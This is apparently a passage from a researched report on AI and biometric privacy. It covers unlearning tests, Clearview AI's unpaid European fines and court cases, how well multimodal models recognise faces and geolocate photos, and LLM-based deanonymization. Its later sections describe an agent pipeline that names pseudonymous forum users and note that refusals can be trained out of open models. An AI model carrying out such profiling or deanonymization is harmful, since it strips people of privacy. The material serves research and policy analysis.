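*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods on 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, with at least 14 questions about each, some asked with a picture and some in text alone. Methods that unlearned from text did better when the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, while methods that also used pictures did better when it had to classify an input containing a picture. How successful a method looks therefore depends partly on the kind of question used to test it.

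The newest benchmark, in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), treats a person as one linked profile of pictures, records and relationships, and tests whether a model can still identify the person through any of them. A model might no longer name Ana from her photograph but still name her when asked who her brother's sister is. This test is closer to what a person who asks for deletion would want. Invented people are probably still easier to forget than celebrities, because a model learns about them in one brief session, whereas facts about a celebrity come from thousands of documents that also mention other people.

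### Knowledge that returns

Unlearning often fails to last. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on language models, concludes that methods based on raising the loss tend to suppress knowledge rather than erase it, and that the knowledge can return after further training on harmless data. Developers often train their models further, as do customers who adapt a model to their own business. An update unrelated to Ana might therefore bring back what an earlier one had suppressed about her.

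*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) offers some evidence that forgetting can last. A model treated with its method answered only 3% of questions about the forgotten facts correctly, even after ordinary further training, though the figure rose to 15% in one harder test. No other method in the comparison held up, and the facts concerned general topics, not private individuals.

Models with public weights are the hardest case, since anyone can train them further and publish the result. In August 2026, CNIL released a new version of a tool that traces which open models derive from which others. It could help a regulator find models derived from one that contains someone's data, but the owners of those models would still have to change them.

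### What an outsider can check

A duty to stop producing something is the easiest kind to check from outside. Ana can ask a chatbot for her address, and a regulator can give a voice model a recording of her and score the similarity. One bad answer proves a failure, but good answers are only evidence that failures are rare. If a model leaks in 1% of attempts, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a tester who gets them can be fairly confident that the leak rate for that kind of question is below 1%. The tester learns nothing about kinds of question that nobody tried. The EDPB likewise counts successful tests only as evidence of resistance to the attacks they covered.

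Checking whether a developer left Ana's pictures out of the training set is much harder. The usual test is membership inference, which often relies on a model having unusually low loss on its training examples. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, cited by the EDPB, that such tests cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. The tester would need to know how the model would have scored if it had been trained without the picture, which again requires the missing *A*(*D*′).

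Planted marks avoid this problem. *SolidMark* (2025) describes a test that puts a border in a random shade around each training picture and later checks whether the model fills in the right shade. A model that never trained on the picture could only guess, so the tester knows how often it would match by luck. Ana could put a random six-digit number in her captions, which a model would guess by luck one time in a million. But a number that appeared only once would probably leave no trace, so failing to find it would not show that the developer had left her out.

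Anyone with the weights and the training records can run better tests. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes software from Meta that runs membership, extraction and reconstruction tests on a developer's own models. CNIL and other French public bodies have been building an open-source equivalent since June 2025 because, according to CNIL's *PANAME*, existing tests take a lot of work to adapt and no common standard exists. In February 2026 they were looking for organisations to try it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026).

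| Duty | Check with ordinary access to the model | Check with the developer's files and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a person's pictures or recordings | None | Search the dataset and backups, though a hidden copy could remain |
| Retrain without the person | Hardly any, unless planted marks turn up | Compare the deletion request with the list of training data and the training logs |
| Unlearn the person approximately | Can find failures but cannot prove success | Run extraction tests, and repeat them after further training |
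| Stop answering about or imitating the person | Repeated queries, after every update | The same queries with the filters switched off |

European law partly makes up for these limits by putting the burden of proof on the developer. The EDPB wants authorities to look for records of where each training source came from, what the developer did to reduce identification, who tested the model, how, and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from these records that a model is anonymous as claimed, it may find, without extracting anyone's data, that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

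## Clearview AI and the limits of cross-border enforcement

Putting the burden of proof on a developer helps a regulator only if the developer takes part in the case. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells searches of a face database to police forces, has ignored most of the European orders against it.

In other respects, Clearview is the easiest case yet for these laws. It copied billions of photographs from the web without asking the people in them and computed an embedding for each face. It did this to identify people, so there is no need to argue about whether the data could identify them. Regulators and plaintiffs in North America, Europe and Australia have won most of their rulings against the company, yet its database has roughly tripled since 2022.

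### How the search works and who buys it

The most detailed public account of the system comes from evidence that Clearview's general counsel gave to a British tribunal. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reproduces the findings. Automated programs visit public web pages and copy the pictures, along with each page's address, any caption, and the profile name if the picture comes from social media. Software discards pictures without a face. A network computes an embedding for each remaining face, and Clearview stores similar embeddings near each other to speed up searches.

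A police officer uploads a photograph to Clearview and gets back up to 120 similar pictures, with links to the pages they came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. The system gives no probability that a match is right, and the officer decides whether the pictures show the same person. The linked pages can supply a name. The Seventh Circuit noted in *In re* (2026), a ruling on the class action against Clearview, that a search can also reveal someone's relationships and their political and religious affiliations.

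In October 2022 Clearview's database held about 20 billion images and, by one estimate, was growing by 75 million a day. Clearview now advertises more than 60 billion, a figure noyb cited in October 2025. Growing from 20 to 60 billion over those three years averages about 36 million images a day, which is about half the estimated rate but still more than one image a year for every person alive.

Clearview's customers are now government agencies and their contractors. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Customs and Border Protection followed in February 2026 with a $225,000 contract, which FedScoop reports includes 15 licences, or $15,000 each. According to Biometric Update, Congress funds the agency's targeting work in broad terms, so tools like Clearview's usually appear only in procurement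 records. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations and had been using the software for months before it published the procurement notice.

Clearview also has a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*).

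### The argument that the pictures were public

Clearview's main defence everywhere has been that it uses only pictures that anyone can see. In the United States it also made a free speech argument. Courts have often treated search engines' collection and ranking of public information as protected speech, and Clearview says it does the same with faces.

Judge Pamela Meyerson of the Cook County Circuit Court rejected Clearview's free speech defence in August 2021, in a suit the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought under BIPA. She accepted that Clearview's work had some elements of speech, but found that BIPA restricted only the computing of faceprints without consent and left the company free to gather and republish the photographs. A restriction that does not depend on the message has to pass a moderately strict test, and she held that BIPA passed it because people cannot replace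 a face once they lose control of it. When Clearview objected that it could not get releases from billions of strangers, she replied that it had caused this problem by making the faceprints first. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, who hears the federal class action in Chicago, also rejected the free speech defence in February 2022.

Both judges decided only whether the suits could proceed, and no US appeals court has ruled on the argument. The argument had more success in Canada. In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench held that the province's rule on publicly available information was too narrow and violated freedom of expression, since it would also require consent for ordinary web indexing. He still upheld the order against Clearview, because the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting the faces. Limiting what a company does with the pictures seems the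 best answer to the search engine comparison because, unlike a ban on all scraping, it need not stop useful services.

In Europe, the argument that the photos were already public depends on the GDPR's exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". The exception fits badly because friends, employers and newspapers post many of the pictures. Even someone who posts a selfie has published the photograph but not the embedding, which is what Article 9 protects. The British tribunals did not have to decide whether Clearview's database consisted of personal data, because Clearview accepted that it did.

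### What the Illinois suits achieved

The May 2022 settlement of the ACLU's suit is still the most effective measure anyone has taken against Clearview. The company agreed to a permanent, nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Macy's had been a customer, and noyb also names Walmart and Bank of America. Clearview also agreed not to sell to any Illinois state or local agency for five years and to let Illinois residents opt out.

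Police forces elsewhere could keep using Clearview, and BIPA's wording makes it hard to stop them. The act does not bind state or local agencies, and section 25 exempts contractors while they work for those agencies, so Clearview could claim the exemption for any search it runs for an Illinois police department.

The exemption has gaps. Clearview computed its embeddings before any particular agency asked for them, and in its early years also did so for shops, so a court could decide that building the database was not work for a government. Section 25 also doesn't mention federal agencies, so for a search by immigration officers Clearview would need another defence, such as the limits on a state's power over federal work, or the argument that the conduct took place outside Illinois. The settlement left these questions open. Its five-year ban on sales to Illinois agencies ends in May 2027,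 after which the exemption may matter a good deal.

The class action was limited instead by how little money Clearview had. If nearly all of Illinois's almost 13 million residents are in the database, damages at the lower rate would come to about $13 billion. The class's lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions.

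So the two sides agreed that the class would get a share of the company's value. If Clearview went public or was sold, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million at the company's 2024 valuation. Otherwise a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or, by September 2027 at the latest, demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since final approval. Class members in Illinois would each get ten shares of the fund, those in California, New York or Virginia five, and those elsewhere one.

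If everyone in the country claimed, there would be about 725 million shares, and before lawyers' fees an Illinois resident would get about 70 cents and a Texas resident about 7 cents. If one person in a hundred claimed, the payments would be about $70 and $7. The fallback, 17% of revenue, was probably worth much less than the stake. For it to be worth $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed about $300 million in revenue over two and a half years. That is about $120 million a year, more than half the company's estimated value.

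None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four who did. Two class members, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the settlement required people to endorse the activity they were suing over. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting them, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. The states argued that without an injunction, the deal should at least let everyone in the country opt out (Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025)).

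Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit set the approval aside on 13 July 2026 on procedural grounds, because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people due a single share. The judges sided with Clearview on the two objections that matter most for privacy. They saw nothing inherently wrong with a settlement that required no change to Clearview's business, because the ACLU's injunction already covered Illinois and the claims available to everyone else were speculative. They also accepted payment as a stake in the company, since the likely alternative was bankruptcy.

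The objectors were right that the stake gave victims a reason to want Clearview to grow, since the company could have raised the value of their claim by scraping more faces and signing more police forces. But the objectors offered no better source of money, and a bankruptcy might have passed the database to a buyer. No law available to the class could stop the scraping outside Illinois, and a settlement could hardly create one. The case is back before Judge Coleman, and the parties may well agree on a similar deal with a separate representative for the one-share group.

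### Fines that nobody can collect

Authorities outside the United States had laws that plainly covered the scraping, and they used them.

| Place | What the authority ordered | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine and deletion, February 2022 | Unpaid |
| Greece | €20 million fine and deletion, July 2022 | Unpaid |
| France | Deletion, December 2021; fines of €20 million and €5.2 million for ignoring the order | Unpaid |
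| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, September 2024 | Unpaid |
| Austria | Deletion of one complainant's data, May 2023 | Criminal complaint, October 2025 |
| Britain | £7.5 million fine and deletion, May 2022 | Still on appeal |
| Canada (three provinces) | Stop collecting and delete, December 2021 | Judges in British Columbia and Alberta upheld the orders |
| Australia | Stop collecting and delete, 2021 | Regulator ended its pursuit in 2024 |

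France, Italy and Greece (Privacy International, *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*) and the Netherlands (Fortune, 2024) have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. In April 2025, a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists found that Clearview had paid none of this (Solomon, *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, 2025), and nothing suggests that it has paid since.

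A tax office normally collects a fine by seizing money or property, and Clearview has none in Europe. No treaty lets a European authority collect from a company's bank account in New York, and American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, although they do enforce many foreign judgments between private parties. Delivering the papers has also been difficult. The Greek consulate in New York tried to serve the penalty notice, but an internal document from September 2024 records that no representative turned up to receive it. In 2025, three years after Italy's fine, an Italian official said he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview formally, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

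A Greek official told Solomon that the authority never expected to be paid and had chosen the maximum fine to name and shame the company. Shaming probably has little effect on a company that sells to police forces in other countries.

European authorities have had more success against Clearview's customers than against the company itself. Sweden's regulator fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they risk large penalties if they use it. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. Europeans are therefore fairly safe from a Clearview search by their own police, but police elsewhere can still search for their faces.

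### Whose face it is

Clearview also says that it cannot comply. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, argued that the company cannot delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen. The GDPR protects people in the EU regardless of citizenship, but nobody can tell from a face where a person lives either.

Clearview built a rough geographic filter for Illinois. After the ACLU settlement, it blocked every picture whose location metadata pointed to the state, and stopped computing embeddings for pictures from servers with Illinois addresses or from web pages with words like "Chicago" in the URL. Canadian regulators cited such measures as evidence that Clearview could do something similar for their provinces.

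Filters based on location data or web domains catch only a small part of the pictures, though. Clearview searched 3 billion of its images in January 2022 and found location data in about 2%, because most sites strip these data from uploaded pictures. At that rate, a location filter would find about 20,000 of every million photographs taken in Illinois. It would also delete a tourist's picture taken in Chicago and keep a Chicagoan's holiday picture from Florida. Excluding national web domains would help more in France than in Illinois, since French newspapers, clubs and schools often use addresses ending in .fr, but it would miss everything on the big social networks.

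An individual request is much easier to honour. The person sends a photograph, and Clearview runs its own search on it and deletes the matches. It has run such opt-out schemes in Illinois and extended them to California and Virginia when new laws there required it. In Europe it mostly doesn't answer requests. Solomon's reporter in the EU asked what data the company held and got no reply. The engineering is the same in both places, so the difference is probably that an American court can enforce an order against Clearview and a Greek authority cannot.

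### The British appeal

Britain is the only European country where Clearview contested its fine, and the main question in the case has been whether British law covers the company. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or if its processing is "related to" monitoring their behaviour there. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU.

The First-tier Tribunal ruled on Clearview's fine in October 2023. It reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so finding out someone's name or height is not monitoring, but finding out where they were, whom they met or what they were carrying is. Clearview's customers use the service to learn such things, so the tribunal found that Clearview's own work was related to monitoring. But it overturned the fine because those customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work it considered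 beyond the reach of the GDPR.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the second part of that decision. It held that the exclusion for state activities doesn't extend to a private company just because states buy its services. It also interpreted "monitoring" more broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting data about people for possible later use, even if no human watches them. The ICO, the British regulator, welcomed the ruling in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), which records that Clearview received permission to appeal in December.

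The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview denied that it monitors behaviour and argued that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also argued that work for foreign states falls outside the law. Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, replied that only states can claim such protection. According to the charity, the foreign-state argument matters only if Clearview is not itself monitoring anyone, because the company claims no immunity for its own activities (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

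No judgment seems to have come out yet. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not decided whether the company broke the law. If the regulator wins there too, it will have to collect the fine from a company with no British office. Greece has been unable to collect its own fine from Clearview since 2022.

### Going after the managers

Fines fall on the company, but criminal charges could reach its managers when they travel. In October 2025, noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its executives. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and section 63 of Austria's data protection act does so for some violations. Managers can be personally liable under section 63 and could face jail, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, said authorities already run cross-border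 cases over stolen bicycles.

A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they do not appear to have announced charges. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator has also been investigating whether it can fine Clearview's directors personally for directing the violations. Charges or personal fines would make trips to Europe risky for the directors, a real but modest burden for executives whose customers are in the Americas.

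A regulator can also stop pursuing a company without establishing that it has complied, as Australia's did with Clearview. A tribunal there upheld the main finding against Clearview in 2023 and the company dropped its challenge, so the order to stop collecting data and to delete it stands. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said further action was not warranted.

### The EU's ban on untargeted face scraping

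Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or from CCTV footage. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it. It applies without proof of harm and regardless of consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state names the authorities that enforce the ban, often the data protection authority where biometrics are involved. No authority seems to have fined anyone under it so far.

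Legislators plainly had Clearview in mind, but the AI Act's ban may not apply to it. The Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, companies that use them there, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that is used there. A company that scrapes European faces in the United States and sells searches only to American agencies arguably falls into none of these groups. The GDPR, through its rule on monitoring people's behaviour, covers Clearview's conduct better than this newer, more specific law. The ban mostly keeps similar companies from starting up in Europe or selling there.

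The ban also hardly applies to training AI models. According to the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, it does not cover scraping faces to train an image generator that draws invented people, because the generator does not recognise anyone. Nor does it cover searching for pictures of one particular person, because that search is targeted. A developer would come closer to breaking the ban by computing an embedding for every face in its training data, which is also the most practical way to find and remove pictures of a person who objects. If the developer kept those embeddings and could search them, it would hold something very like a facial recognition database.

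### What would be different for a model developer

Most of what protected Clearview in Europe would not protect a large AI developer. Google, Meta and OpenAI have offices, bank accounts and paying customers there, and regulators can deliver legal documents to them by hand. These companies also offer services to people in the EU, so the GDPR applies to them without proof that they monitor anyone. Experts who spoke to Solomon said the GDPR does work against companies with an established presence in the EU.

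Whether a foreign company wants customers in a country may matter more for enforcement than whether it has an office there. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no office in the EU, Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a form for objecting to training. The same regulator had fined Clearview a year earlier and received no response. A company that wants to do business in a country has to deal with its regulators, at least until it can challenge them in court.

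A training set scraped from the web has the same patchy location data as Clearview's, so an order to remove everyone in France from a model would also fail because the developer couldn't reliably tell who lives there. The developer would also find it harder to honour one person's deletion request, because Clearview can look up a face and delete its embedding, while a trained model has no entry to delete. Orders about what a model does when someone uses it in France avoid the location problem, since a developer usually knows roughly where its users are.

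Enforcement would also remain weak where developers work for governments. If the Court of Appeal accepts Clearview's argument about foreign state clients, a developer could use it to cover any processing for a foreign defence ministry or police force. It could hardly apply the argument to a chatbot that the public uses. The AI Act separately excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

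Clearview's other advantages are also available to small operators. PimEyes, a public face search site, is believed to be registered in Belize. It denies processing biometric data and says it only indexes photographs. Similar services take payment in cryptocurrency and do not say who runs them. Anyone with a downloaded recognition model and a scraper can build another such service. The authorities that cannot collect fines from Clearview, which has a known address in New York, have even less hope of finding the owners of these services.

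## Models that identify and profile people

Clearview can name a stranger because it keeps billions of embeddings linked to web pages. A general AI model has no such index, but it can still name some people from a photograph, estimate where it was taken, and guess a commenter's age or income. These abilities are mostly by-products of training on captioned pictures and ordinary text, and much of the law written for fingerprints and face templates does not apply to them.

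### Recognising a face

The standard test of face recognition is to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Half the pairs do, so guessing would score 50%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, ran this test on 27 open multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. Nine of them scored within half a percentage point of guessing. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, against 97.3% for a network built for face recognition. When the two pictures were taken 30 years apart, Qwen2-VL scored 66.0% and the dedicated network 98.3%.

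An accuracy of 81% is far too low for searching a crowd. If the errors divide evenly between missed and false matches, the model wrongly matches about 19% of pairs of different people, so comparing one photograph with 1,000 strangers would return about 190 wrong people. Qwen2-VL was also much less accurate on African faces (60.4%) than on white ones (76.7%). The researchers could not test commercial models because of the datasets' licences, and newer models may do better.

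To name a face without a second picture to compare it with, a model must have learned the link between face and name in training, and the person's fame matters a great deal. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested the open model InternVL3.5-14B on four photographs each of several celebrities. The model named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time and Cristiano Ronaldo once. It never named Lionel Messi correctly, and twice called him Ronaldo.

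Image generators have a similar gap between famous and obscure people. In *NAMESAKES* (2026), which uses 1,269 names from Wikipedia, generated faces tended to look more like the real person when that person's page had more views. For the least famous tenth, a classifier could hardly tell a generator's response to the real name from its response to an altered one, scoring between 0.41 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

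A model working from memory alone is unlikely to name a private person correctly, though it may well give a wrong name. According to *SAKE* (2026), models that have never learned a minor influencer's face often give a plausible but incorrect answer.

Even when a model names the right person, it may not be relying on the face. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one in 132 famous photographs. When asked who was in the picture, six of the 36 models tested still named the public figure at least half the time, and one did so in 72.7% of its answers. When asked only whether the picture was authentic, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash named the public figure in 74.2% of its answers. It often identified the edit, but in 32.6% of all its answers it named the public figure and called the picture genuine.

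These models recognised the composition of a well-known photograph. They can also recognise some famous faces without the surrounding scene, since the researchers used only people whom the open model Kimi-K3 could name from a portrait alone. But a high score on a test of famous pictures is weak evidence of how well a model would name the same politician in a tourist's snapshot.

### Finding where somebody took a photograph

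Older geolocation software either compared a photograph with a huge reference collection or assigned it to a region of a map. *GeoShield* (2025) describes general models as unexpectedly good at locating photographs, although nobody trained them specifically to do it. They can combine clues such as road markings, plants, building styles and the language on signs.

In 2025 Luo and colleagues gave 50 photographs to OpenAI's o3 model, which placed 60% of them within a mile of the correct location. With so few photographs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

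Standard rankings have probably made general models look weaker than they are. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 56% to 98% of the test pictures in the benchmarks they examined came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. A specialised system can then do well by recognising a photographer's habits. When the researchers rebuilt the reference data for two benchmarks to exclude the test photographers, the two leading systems fell to third and fourth, behind two general models with no special training.

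Other researchers have tried to measure what an ordinary holiday picture reveals. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes a test set of 525 outdoor photographs taken by eight members of a research group and filtered to reduce landmarks and other direct clues. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), Wang, Shao and Kim tested models on Korean street views and found that the information supplied with a picture mattered more than the model's size or design. Revealing captions raised accuracy substantially. The models also guessed big cities too often, which gives people in small towns a little protection.

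Knowing where a person lives can greatly narrow down who they are. A circle with a one-mile radius covers about 3.1 square miles, so in a suburb with 3,000 people per square mile it holds about 9,400 residents. Gender and rough age might reduce that to about 600, and a school badge could narrow it much further.

### What developers let their models say

In 2023, before releasing picture input widely, OpenAI held back face recognition and analysis because some jurisdictions require consent for using biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. An OpenAI policy researcher said the technology could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but did not match faces to pictures across the internet as Clearview does. OpenAI reported later that year in its system card for GPT-4V, a document on safety tests, that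 the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people.

OpenAI also restricts its customers through its usage policies, which ConductAtlas tracks. Customers may not build face recognition databases without consent, run real-time biometric identification in public places, or classify people by their behaviour, traits or biometric data. The ban on classifying people includes "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes".

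Anthropic has had the strictest rule about faces. Its instructions for Claude, published in 2024, told the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind", though Claude could discuss someone the user had named. Google's generative AI policy forbids users from tracking people without their consent or using biometrics without legally required consent, and xAI's acceptable use policy forbids users from violating people's privacy. Neither Google nor xAI seems to have promised that its model will refuse to name a person in a photograph.

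No published test seems to have asked all four companies' current models to name private people, and the available evidence is indirect. In *Mandela-Bench*, GPT-5.6 named the missing public figure in 23.5% of its answers when asked about authenticity, compared with 74.2% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. A stricter rule at OpenAI on naming people could explain the gap, but Bao and colleagues were not testing refusals, and GPT-5.6 may have mentioned names less often for other reasons.

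Some older OpenAI models refused to identify people even when they did not need to remember anyone from training. In *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when researchers gave it a labelled picture of a person and asked whether that person was in another one. It attributed this to safety rules, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence. In *Face-Human-Bench* (2025), the GPT-4o that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud answered that it could not read an expression because the face was blurred, so the service may have been altering pictures before the model received them. That would be a firmer safeguard than a refusal, because users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing but cannot undo blurring by rewording a question.

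Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, measured how much ability a model's refusals can hide. They invented 40 people and gave each ten pictures and a written record containing details such as addresses and travel. The models had to work out which items belonged to the same person, sometimes in several steps, such as from a face to a place to an identity.

| Model | Share of linking tasks done correctly | Accuracy when it answered | Refusals |
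|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | Nearly half |

GPT-5 had one of the lowest scores only because it refused so often. Its refusal rate also varied with reasoning effort and language, which have nothing to do with privacy. It refused about 30% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 68% at high effort. At medium effort, it refused 43% of English questions and 56% of Chinese ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 81%. Anthropic's rule concerned naming people from their faces, and a model can comply with it while still matching records that a user supplies.

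The people in the benchmark are invented, so it measures linking rather than what a model knows about real people. It still gives a reason to doubt that refusals can protect people once a model's weights are public. Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, hardly ever refused, and further training can remove refusals from a model that has them.

### Which kinds of identification the law covers

Biometric law works best when someone first enrols people in a database. In June 2026 *Wired* reported that Meta's AI app contained code for an inactive feature called NameTag, apparently designed to tell wearers of its smart glasses whom they were looking at. Meta removed the code the next day (Dellinger, 2026, *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*). To name private people reliably, such a feature would need to compare their faces with stored ones, so BIPA, CUBI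 and Article 9 of the GDPR would plainly apply, as the plaintiffs in the smart-glasses suit argue.

People can also be enrolled in a general model. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) attached a memory to a model and registered 20 people's faces in it by name. Given a new photograph of one of them, the model could recall the person's name and use it to find a fact in the conversation, such as that Anna is a teacher. This kind of memory entry serves the same function as a biometric template, and there is no good reason for the law to treat it differently.

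A company could also fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small dataset, until its weights link faces to names. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes a test for this that uses about 25 photographs of each person, with some held back from training to check whether the model can identify the people in them. A developer who fine-tunes a model this way has deliberately tied known faces to known names, so a court could reasonably treat the training as enrolment even though no list of templates exists.

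The outcome of BIPA's capability test is much less certain when a model learned a famous face from captions. *Mandela-Bench* gives developers a partial defence, because the model may have recognised the famous picture without measuring the face. An expert could check this by cropping the picture to the face alone. If the model still gives the right name, it is identifying the face. The plaintiffs who could prove their case this way would mostly be celebrities and politicians, whom a privacy law has the least reason to protect from recognition.

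A model that names someone from the scene, a caption or a web search uses no biometric identifier. These methods will probably matter more over time, because developers are adding search to fill gaps in models' knowledge. The method in *SAKE* lets a model retrieve outside information when it encounters an unfamiliar person. Neither BIPA nor CUBI restricts geolocation, because it doesn't measure the body.

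### Guessing facts from what people write

A language model can profile people from text alone, because predicting the next word well requires learning which phrases go with which kinds of people and places. A commuter who complains about waiting to make a hook turn, a manoeuvre in which drivers turn right from the left lane, probably lives in Melbourne, which is famous for the rule. Someone who asks whether metformin is safe with alcohol probably has diabetes or a related condition. Mentions of school years, rent or shift work similarly point to age and income.

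Weak clues become strong evidence when combined. Suppose one in 1,000 people on a forum lives in Melbourne, and Melburnians mention hook turns 200 times as often as everyone else. One such mention raises the odds that the writer lives in Melbourne from 1:999 to about 1:5, a probability of 17%. If the same person also uses a local nickname that is 50 times as common in Melbourne, and the two clues are independent, the odds become 10:1, or 91%. Training rewards guesses that match this calculation, though the model does not carry it out explicitly.

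In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess agreed with human annotators who had studied the same comments about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses agreed with them 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that having people do this work cost 100 times as much and took 240 times as long as using a model.

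An AI model can also use a profile to find a person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages. They removed direct identifiers and gave the resulting profiles to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, a recall of 67%. It named 25 wrongly and mostly gave no answer for the rest, for a precision of 90%, the share of its answers that were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

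The researchers also ran the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after partly redacting them. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, although the researchers could check these matches only by hand.

For larger experiments, they replaced the agent with a four-step pipeline. One model summarises what each account reveals, and software converts the summaries into embeddings and finds the most similar candidates. A stronger model then compares the leading candidates in detail, and the pipeline names someone only if the confidence score is high enough. They compared the pipeline with the method Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

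| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match one Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match one Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Near 0% |

On the first task, embeddings alone found only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the detailed comparison. The figure for the film forums was low because the profiles contained only film reviews and nearly half the users had a single film in common across the forums. At 90% precision, the pipeline found 3.1% of users who shared one film and 48.1% of those who shared ten or more, so posting less offers some protection.

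The tests favour the attacker in two ways. People who link their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and every person searched for had an account among the candidates, whereas real attackers would also search for many people who have none. If only 1,000 of 10,000 LinkedIn users were on Hacker News, and the pipeline made wrong guesses for the others as often as it did in the test (about 0.46% of the time), it would match 451 people correctly and link about 46 to somebody else's posts. Its precision would fall from 99% to 91%, which is still good enough for a scammer.

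Lermen and colleagues expect recall to fall slowly as the number of candidates grows. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate about 45% recall at 90% precision among a million candidates. They add that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is the cost.

Consumer products can also prompt people to research others. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that after a woman shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, Meta AI began suggesting that she look up information about her own family.

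### Biometric rules and profiling

BIPA offers almost no protection against these methods, because a comment about traffic contains no listed identifier and the act expressly excludes writing samples. The argument that writing style is biometric is slightly stronger under European law, since the GDPR's definition includes behavioural characteristics that can single a person out. Lermen and colleagues extracted writing style among other features, but most of the clues in their experiments were facts about people's lives, which are not biometric.

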